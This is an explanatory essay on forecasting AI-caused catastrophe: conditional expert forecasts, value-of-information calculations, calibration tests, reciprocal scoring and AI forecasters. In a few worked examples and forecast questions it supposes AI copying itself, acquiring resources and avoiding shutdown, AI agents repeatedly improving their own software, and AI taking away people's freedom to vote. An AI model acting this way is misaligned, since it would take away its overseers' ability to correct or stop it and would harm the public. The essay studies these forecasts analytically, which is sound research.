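LEAP's experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the slow scenario as AI that is no more than a capable assistant, and the rapid one as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full descriptions from the panel's first wave.

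In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. It writes good literature reviews but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and household robots can load a dishwasher slowly, with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or less. Robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world. A moderate scenario lies between the two. All three describe what AI can do at a reasonable cost, whether or not people choose to use it.

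| Median expert forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030 and by 5 for the later dates. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

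The unconditional forecasts lie between the other two, as they should. If the experts put the overall risk by 2050 at 2%, and think moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, they can give rapid progress at most a 25% chance. At that chance, a 1% risk under slow progress and a 5% risk under rapid progress average to 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. This bound is approximate because it treats the medians as one person's beliefs.

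The median expert attributed about 67% of global catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, AI accounts for about 2 percentage points of a 7% total, which also leaves about 5%. The experts as a group therefore seem to expect fast AI progress to increase the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes.

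The condition is less solid than the percentages. Murphy and colleagues plan to settle it in December 2030 by asking the panel to vote on which scenario best matches progress up to then. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The institute at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but corrected its wording after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expected vote share differs from a probability because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario may also be sure that another scenario will win.

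Each scenario also combines abilities that may not arrive at the same time. By 2030, automated researchers might work as fast as in the rapid scenario while household robots still need help with the dishwasher, as in the slow one. Murphy and colleagues ask panellists to pick the scenario that fits best overall, so two people who agree about everything AI can do could still choose different scenarios.

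### A capability score six months ahead

AIRO's AI models use a narrower condition. They forecast the top score of any AI system on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, and then forecast the probability of catastrophe given particular scores. On September 10, 2026, their median forecast of the top score for March 10, 2027 was 176, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. When each model assumed its own 75th-percentile score, which it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. Multiplying AIRO's unconditional forecast of 0.47% by 1.42 gives about 0.67%.

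The factor is far smaller than LEAP's because a somewhat better score next spring is compatible with many futures, including most of those in which AI never outperforms the best humans. The condition's advantage is that an outside group publishes the score on a known date, so in March 2027 anyone can check whether the models change their forecasts by roughly the amount they predicted. But the index measures general ability, so a high score can't show whether safeguards have improved at the same pace.

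### How much an answer would change a forecast

A condition can be easy to observe and still be useless, if learning the answer would change nobody's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated each question's value of information, which is how much uncertainty a forecaster expects to lose by learning the answer. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for an event with probability p is

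H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the nearer event, the value of learning about C is today's entropy minus the average entropy afterwards:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

In the report's example, a forecaster, Alice, puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. Her estimate if it didn't must then be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%, to be consistent with an overall risk of 20%.

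| What Alice has learned | Chance of learning it | Risk of catastrophe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 20% | 0.500 |
| AI did this by 2030 | 35% | 28% | 0.593 |
| AI did not do this by 2030 | 65% | 15.7% | 0.435 |

The average entropy after the answer is 0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435, or 0.490. Alice therefore expects the answer to remove about 0.010 of the original 0.500, roughly 2% of her uncertainty. This is about as good as the questions the concerned group found most informative, though it seems small for a question that would move the forecast by several percentage points.

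Dramatic events often score badly in this calculation because they are unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the sceptics thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether it happened.

### How far the best questions would close the gap

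The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks, the median estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among its 11 concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among its 11 sceptics. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

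Participants looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would bring the concerned participants and the sceptics closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for every pairing of a concerned participant with a sceptic. In the median pair, the two forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would reduce the expected gap by about 5%, to about 21.5 points.

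If METR found these abilities, the concerned participant in that pair would raise their forecast from 22.9% to 30.5% and the sceptic would raise theirs only from 0.20% to 0.22%, so they would end up further apart. The expected gap still shrinks because both thought a negative result more likely, and that result would lower the concerned participant's forecast to 19.4%. A few other concerned participants said that finding these abilities would reassure them, since it would show that the tests work.

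Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These people were five well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. Knowing whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year, or whether the government would require testing before AI systems are deployed, had no value to the median member of either group.

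Part of the difficulty is that someone who puts the probability at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less to begin with. A better question may still exist, but this evidence suggests that the events of 2030 are unlikely to produce agreement about 2100.

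### Better questions from interviews

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find informative questions. They asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the interviewee's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Interviewees arranged these events in a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and shows a new probability of extinction along each path.

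The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated a selection of these alongside ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

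The best interview question for 2030 was about AI systems taking basic freedoms from many people, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voters from voting in a national election. On average, learning the answer would remove 3.6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The figure was 6.3% for a 2050 question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, and 0.28% for the highest-scoring popular question, which was about OpenAI's alignment announcement.

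The ninefold improvement is real progress, but from a very low starting point. It also rests on only a few sceptics, whose average estimate of extinction risk was about 0.25%, so one strong opinion could raise a question's average substantially. The comparison is slightly unfair to the websites too, because their users mostly pick questions they find interesting in themselves. The study still shows that the number of people forecasting a question is a poor guide to how much its answer would reveal about extinction.

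### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A conditional forecast describes what someone would believe after learning that the condition is true. It doesn't show what would happen if someone made the condition true. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of AI safety regulation. New rules might reduce the risk, but news that the US government had passed them could also mean that AI had become alarming enough to make the government act. A forecaster could sensibly become more worried on hearing the news, even while thinking that the rules help.

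Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident in the next few years. Parliament passes a safety law in 60% of the futures with an incident and in 10% of those without. An incident reveals that AI is dangerous, so the later risk of catastrophe without the law is 20% after an incident and 2% otherwise. The law halves the risk in both cases. In 10,000 such futures, the results would be:

| Future | Number of futures | Risk in each | Catastrophes |
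|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, law passes | 1,200 | 10% | 120 |
| Incident, no law | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| No incident, law passes | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| No incident, no law | 7,200 | 2% | 144 |

The law passes in 2,000 futures, 128 of which end in catastrophe, so the risk given the law is 6.4%. Without the law, 304 of 8,000 futures end in catastrophe, or 3.8%. Yet the law halves the risk, which would be 5.6% if parliament never passed it and 2.8% if parliament passed it in every future. Someone comparing only the first two figures, though both are correct forecasts, might conclude that the law makes catastrophe more likely.

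The difference disappears if the forecaster also conditions on the incident, because the law halves the risk whether or not the incident happens. Conditioning in this way works only for common causes that someone has thought to include. Otherwise, the organiser has to ask directly what the law would change if everything before its passage stayed the same, which is harder to imagine and impossible to check in any single case.

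Participants in the 2023 study could have read their instructions either way, but their comments suggest that most treated the condition as evidence. One concerned participant would have lowered their estimate to about 25% if the economy grew by more than 15% in a year. They thought such growth would mean that people had already lived through a year with extremely capable AI, not that it would make anyone safer.

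LEAP's fivefold difference needs the same care. Rapid progress might occur mainly in futures where companies compete fiercely and governments impose few rules, and those conditions would be dangerous in themselves. A policy that slowed AI down without changing those conditions might reduce the risk by much less than a factor of five. The reduction might be larger if the policy also gave governments time to write better rules.

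### Forecasts conditional on policy

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop on how policies might change that risk. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports median forecasts from about 20 forecasters and subject experts, although only five or six people answered a typical question.

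One danger the participants considered was that AI agents built on language models would repeatedly improve their own software. They gave this a 90% chance without rules to stop the models from calling themselves through their programming interfaces, a 67% chance with such rules, and a 60% chance if export controls also banned Americans from openly releasing the most powerful models. They gave only a 7% chance that the rules would exist by 2027, and a 5% chance that both policies would.

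Aldred takes the drop from 90% to 67% as a sign that the rules could have a large effect. Another result from the workshop shows why it is risky to read the drop as causal. Participants gave a 30% chance of US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it didn't. If warning events also make interface rules more likely, the 67% disproportionately reflects alarming futures and understates how much the rules would help. If competent governments are more likely to pass such rules, the 67% could overstate the benefit. With so few forecasters per question, the figures are best used to pick policies for further study.

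A larger study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, dealt with part of this problem by making capabilities and safeguards separate conditions. In it, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. A global catastrophe would require about 8,000 times as many deaths.

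| What the experts supposed | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the influenza capability added, about 90%. Both forecasts assume the same capability, so the difference between them can't arise from safeguards being more common in futures where AI is more capable. That difference is therefore better evidence about policy than a simple comparison of futures with and without the law, but it is still an opinion about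 safeguards that nobody had tested on that scale.

The virology result shows how a forecast should change when its condition is met. Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5% for 2028, five times their headline figure. They could reasonably choose a figure below 1.5%. They might have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would have many other dangerous abilities, and an early pass could mean that the test was easier than they thought. Conditional forecasts rely on the condition meaning the same thing when it is met as when the forecast was made, and with AI tests it often doesn't.

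### When the condition never happens

Forecasting websites usually void a conditional question if its condition doesn't come true. Nobody gains or loses points, and on a prediction market traders get their money back. If the condition does come true, the organiser scores the forecast as usual. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters still maximise their expected score by reporting the conditional probability they believe, because their answer affects their score only if the condition holds.

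The weakness of conditional forecasts is that they provide limited feedback. A forecaster who gives the risk with and without a six-month pause in AI development can be scored on only one of the two. The difference between them, which is what a policymaker wants to know, can never be scored. If the pause has a 5% chance of happening, careful work on the forecast that assumes it has only a one-in-20 chance of being rewarded. In LEAP's case, a vote for "moderate" in 2030 would leave both the slow and the rapid forecasts unscored.

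A conditional question is voided if its condition never happens. An organiser can avoid this by asking instead for the probability that the condition happens and the probability that both the condition and the catastrophe happen. Dividing the second by the first gives the conditional forecast. For example, a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of a pause and a 0.2% chance of a pause followed by catastrophe implies a 4% risk of catastrophe after a pause. However, the division magnifies small errors. If the 0.2% should have been 0.3%, the risk after a pause becomes 6%.

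Voiding is a particular problem when officials act on the forecasts. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes AI forecasters that can read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They would estimate, for example, the chance of a biological disaster within a year if a company deploys a new model, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. If the regulator then blocked the model, it would never be deployed and nobody could score the forecast. Only the reassuring forecasts could be scored, so a system could raise false alarms about every powerful model without ever being marked wrong.

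## Testing whether long-range forecasts are calibrated

A single resolved forecast is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If someone gave a 5% chance to an event that then happened, they may have been badly wrong, or the event may have been one of the 5% of such events they expected to happen. Testing calibration takes many resolved forecasts, so researchers can only test collapse forecasts indirectly.

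### How to measure calibration

The usual method is to sort a forecaster's resolved forecasts into bins, one for each stated probability, and count how often the events in each bin happened. Here is an invented record of 200 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 50% | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| 90% | 40 | 37 | 92.5% |

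This forecaster is close to calibrated. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, turns such a record into one number. For a forecast f and an outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

Brier = (f − x)²

A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The average score over N forecasts splits into two parts. If n is the number of forecasts in a bin and q is how often its events happened, then

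average Brier = (1/N) Σ n(f − q)² + (1/N) Σ nq(1 − q)

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration and comes to 0.001 here. The second, called refinement, measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, and comes to 0.145. Refinement matters because calibration alone is easy to achieve. Of the 200 events, 77 happened, so someone who answered 38.5% every time would be perfectly calibrated without showing which events were more likely. Their Brier score would be 0.237, much worse than the forecaster's 0.146.

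Even 100 forecasts of 10% give only a rough test of calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would often see anything from 7 to 13 of the events happen by luck. Testing smaller probabilities takes far more data. If someone gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events, and 1% is the true probability, there is still a 37% chance that none happens. It would take about 330 such events, all failing to happen, to favour a true probability of 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1.

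Researchers disagree about whether anyone can test forecasts even for US presidential elections, which happen every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) are pessimistic in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. Berry (2024) replies in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* that several statistical methods work sooner, and that forecasts which have survived many elections are probably informative. Forecasts of global collapse by 2100 have not yet been tested against an outcome. They are harder to test because they concern a single event, the date is 74 years away, most of the probabilities are small, and nobody would be alive to score them if the event were extinction.

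### What quiet years can show

Each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the yearly risk is low. To see how much, compare two theories with hazard rates h₁ and h₂. After T quiet years, the evidence favours the first theory by a factor of

((1 − h₁) / (1 − h₂))^T

Suppose the annual risk of collapse is 0.02% under one theory and 0.2%, ten times as high, under another. The chance of fifty years without a collapse is 99.0% under the first theory and 90.5% under the second, so observing fifty such years favours the first by a factor of only about 1.1.

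| Quiet years | Factor favouring 0.02% over 0.2% | Belief in the lower rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.007 | 50.2% |
| 50 | 1.09 | 52.3% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 1,300 | 10 | 91% |

A single catastrophe would favour the higher rate by a factor of ten in the year it happened, but the lower rate would gain that much support only after more than a millennium without one.

The four years since the 2022 tournament provide little evidence about which of its two groups is more accurate. The experts gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 9%. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.29% and 0.12% a year, so four years without a catastrophe favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.007. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, the experts gave 0.35% and the superforecasters 0.01%. Although the superforecasters' estimate was 35 times lower,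 reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe would favour them by a factor of only 1.003.

Waiting is therefore hopeless as a test, and researchers have looked for substitutes.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

One substitute is to score old long-range forecasts on other subjects. Open Philanthropy tried this and learned little, because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge and few came with a probability. A follow-up study it commissioned had similar problems.

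A small set of usable forecasts exists. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, with a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some participants were subject specialists and the rest were highly educated generalists.

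The table gives their average Brier scores. The base-rate rule assigns every question in a set the same probability, equal to the share of the events that happened. No forecaster could have known that share in advance, so the rule is fairly hard to beat.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
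| Nuclear weapons, base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but still had some accuracy at 25 years. The proliferation specialists assigned an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists' averages were 52% and 13%. Specialist knowledge didn't help with forecasts about borders.

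This is evidence, though not much, against the view that nobody can forecast anything so far ahead. The proliferation result depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and say they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country.

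The study's worst limitation for collapse forecasts is that its answer sheet offered only multiples of 10%, and participants had to round anything below 5% down to zero. About 65% of answers were zeros. The study therefore can't show whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 4% one. The median forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 from the 2022 tournament, LEAP and AIRO range from 0.73% to 6%, all below 10%, the lowest nonzero answer allowed.

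The same participants also answered one question much more relevant to collapse. In 1997 they estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within each of four time horizons.

| Average forecast of nuclear use in combat | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Generalists | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

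Nobody had used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists scored better than the generalists. But 25 years without nuclear use are only 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' 11% forecast as under the generalists' 18% (0.89 / 0.82). Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no use in that time. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (higher is worse). The two groups' forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost identical, so knowing which group has done better so far doesn't help with the longer forecasts.

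Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is the wrong way to score forecasts of catastrophes. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.998 and 0.980, although the second person thought it ten times as likely. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event given probability f happens, gives them 6.9 and 4.6. It penalises people much more for dismissing something that then happens, as a society worried about catastrophes should want.

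Other evidence on how accuracy changes with the time horizon is more limited. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters, asked mostly about the near future. *How feasible is long range forecasting* extrapolates from its results and finds them at least compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy. A former prediction-market trader replied in the comments that there is no general answer, since anyone can forecast that the Sun will exist in ten years but nobody can forecast a coin toss. The difference between the weapons and border results supports this view.

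### Short-range questions from the same people

The 2022 tournament allowed a more direct test because its participants also answered questions that would resolve within a few years. If the people who did well on those questions had given systematically higher or lower probabilities of catastrophe than the others, that would be a reason to move towards their estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the results for the first 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The difference of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and these experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations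 below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the first rule but not the second.

Experts' forecasts were less accurate than superforecasters' on climate technology but more accurate on AI. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

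| AI outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had thought this very unlikely, but the experts gave it 3.7 times as much probability. This result is far more useful for comparing the two groups' accuracy than fifty years without a catastrophe would be, but it tests their forecasts of how fast AI improves, not their forecasts of catastrophe. The four outcomes also shouldn't count as four independent successes for the experts, because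 anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all of them.

The superforecasters' own answers give some idea of how much the mistake should change their estimates of risk. After the tournament, participants forecast the risk of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, with AGI meaning roughly that cheap AI can replace human labour entirely. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered put the risk of extinction caused by AI at 0.225% and the risk of extinction given AGI at 1%, while the experts put them at 2% and 6%. So a superforecaster who now expects AGI much sooner should probably raise their estimate several times over. They would still be well below the experts, because most of the disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists.

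The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, which is the most important result for choosing between the groups. Each person's accuracy score is based on only 38 questions, though, so it is noisy enough to hide a weak link. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that several forecasters with excellent recent records, including Samotsvety and Metaculus, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but conceded that this is a tiny and hand-picked sample.

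More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to compare forecasters' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over 28.

### Scoring people on one another's forecasts

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its distant questions, so forecasts could be scored without waiting for the outcomes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic design, in which an organiser divides good forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and aim for the truth, the best way to match its answer is to do the same. Astral Codex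 Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the truth a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on a wrong answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy answer is zero, a quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three say zero, or all three say 100 million, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. But if everybody knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and expects careful work to lead to the same number, the others have to do it too to win.

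To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 members of the public ten questions about the following month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They offered one group bonuses for answers close to the real outcome (ordinary scoring) and another for answers close to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). A third group had the same chance of a bonus whatever they answered. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which also graded the ranges people gave, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring but still clearly better than no incentive.

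Reciprocal scoring makes people try, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes their forecasts about 2100 accurate, because the superforecasters were answering the kind of question they are known to be good at. The main objection is that the method rewards forecasters for agreeing, even when they agree on something false.

Karger and colleagues' own model shows how this could happen. A forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. The forecast that suits them best is

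f = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

In the model, each person has independent and unbiased information, so they expect the others to agree with them. Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks the risk is 10% but expects everyone else to say 2%. If the two weights are equal, they should report 6%. If the prize matters three times as much, they should report 4%.

Karger and colleagues answer part of this objection. If the forecaster's reason for disagreeing is a fact that others might have missed, each member of a 50-person team might have a 10% chance of finding it independently. The chance that all of them miss it is then 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams therefore make private information rare, but they don't help against an assumption that nearly everyone shares. For example, in 2022, a superforecaster who privately gave AI a 50% chance of olympiad gold by 2025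 would have scored best by predicting that other superforecasters would say about 2%.

The 2022 tournament reduced the pressure on participants to adjust their answers by collecting their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts. But participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, gave lower risks of catastrophe, while participants who were more accurate on real outcomes did not. If reciprocal scores were a good guide to accuracy, we would expect the more accurate participants to show at least a slight tendency towards lower estimates too. The case for favouring the lower estimates is therefore weaker than it looked in 2022.

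### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known comparison, a continuing test called ForecastBench. Half of its questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

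In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Cassi's system, which searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

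The superforecasters in this comparison last took part in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates how they would have done since, and those estimates get less reliable every month. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself lists the age of the data as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

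*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) notes that entrants receive the current market price with each market question. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions to test by August 2026, 442 did worse than they would have by copying that price, and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, beat it by more than luck could explain. A tie between two forecasters who both roughly match the market is therefore weak evidence about either one's independent judgement.

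*AI forecasting in 2026* discusses another difficulty. When researchers test a model on past events, its web searches may turn up pages that give away the answer. Metaculus avoids this by running a regular contest on events that haven't happened yet, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them for comparison with the ten best bots. A comparison on 99 questions can only show a fairly large difference in skill.

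The ForecastBench results still make it reasonable to take AI forecasts about the next few months seriously. They provide much weaker support for AIRO's and superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100.

People and systems that expect little to change tend to score well in short-range contests, because over three months most governments stay in power and few wars start or end. This is partly why the no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament. The same habit of betting on the status quo also produces low estimates of collapse, whether or not those estimates are right.

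Short contests also contain hardly any events with a true probability of 1% or less, so they provide almost no practice at telling 1% from 0.1%. Extending a forecast to a later date is a separate skill. A constant hazard that gives a 10% risk over five years gives 41% over 25. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than a constant hazard would imply. They may have expected the danger to fade, or they may have stayed too close to their first number, which is a well-known tendency. Someone with that tendency could be perfectly calibrated at five years and still give forecasts for 2100 that are much too low.

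### Collapse predictions that have fallen due

People have long predicted collapse by particular dates, and many of those dates have passed. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed millions that decade, far fewer than he predicted, and the world's population has more than doubled since 1968. On Turner's reading of World3, collapse would arrive by about 2015. Yudkowsky gave 2010 as the date for destruction by nanotechnology.

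In 1980 Ehrlich also bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over ten years. All five fell, and Ehrlich paid. He would have won over many other ten-year periods. This famous defeat for pessimism is a single resolved forecast, which is too little to test calibration.

The failure of past predictions does not show that forecasts of global collapse are always wrong, because if one had come true, few people would be left to study the record. This selection effect, called the anthropic shadow, also biases records of survival.

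The predictions people remember are also an unrepresentative sample. A book that confidently names a date becomes famous, and is remembered as a mistake when the prediction fails. A 1968 book that put the chance of mass starvation in the 1970s at 5% would have sold fewer copies, and nobody would cite it as wrong. Lists of failures also usually leave out predictions about single countries, some of which did better. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. The Soviet Union lasted until 1991, which is a fairly good result for a collapse forecast made two decades earlier.

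Some warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. This is hard to show in Ehrlich's case, because the new crop varieties that raised harvests in India and Pakistan were already spreading when his book appeared.

The failed forecasts are still some evidence against certainty. Suppose ten people each gave a 90% chance to a different disaster and none of the disasters happened. If their probabilities had been right and the disasters unrelated, the chance of that would have been one in ten billion. If they had each said 5%, there would have been about a 60% chance of seeing no disasters. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly sure that civilisation will collapse by a given year, particularly if they have been nearly sure before, but hardly any reason to distrust a forecast of 5%.

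## Combining estimates and reporting a number

A forecaster who tries several methods will probably get different answers. Suppose a base rate gives a 3% chance of collapse by 2100, an expert panel gives 10% and a simulation gives 90%. If all three refer to the same event, date and condition, the forecaster can weight each answer by the probability that its method is the one to trust. With weights of 30% for the base rate, 60% for the panel and 10% for the simulation, the combined estimate is 0.30 × 3% + 0.60 × 10% + 0.10 × 90%, or about 16%.

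The simulation supplies more than half of that total, even though the forecaster thinks it is probably wrong. Moving half of its weight to the panel would lower the estimate to about 12%, so the weight on the most extreme answer needs the most justification. The methods also need to be reasonably independent. If the panel's members had already read the simulation's results, weighting both would partly count the simulation twice.

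### Allowing for a flawed argument

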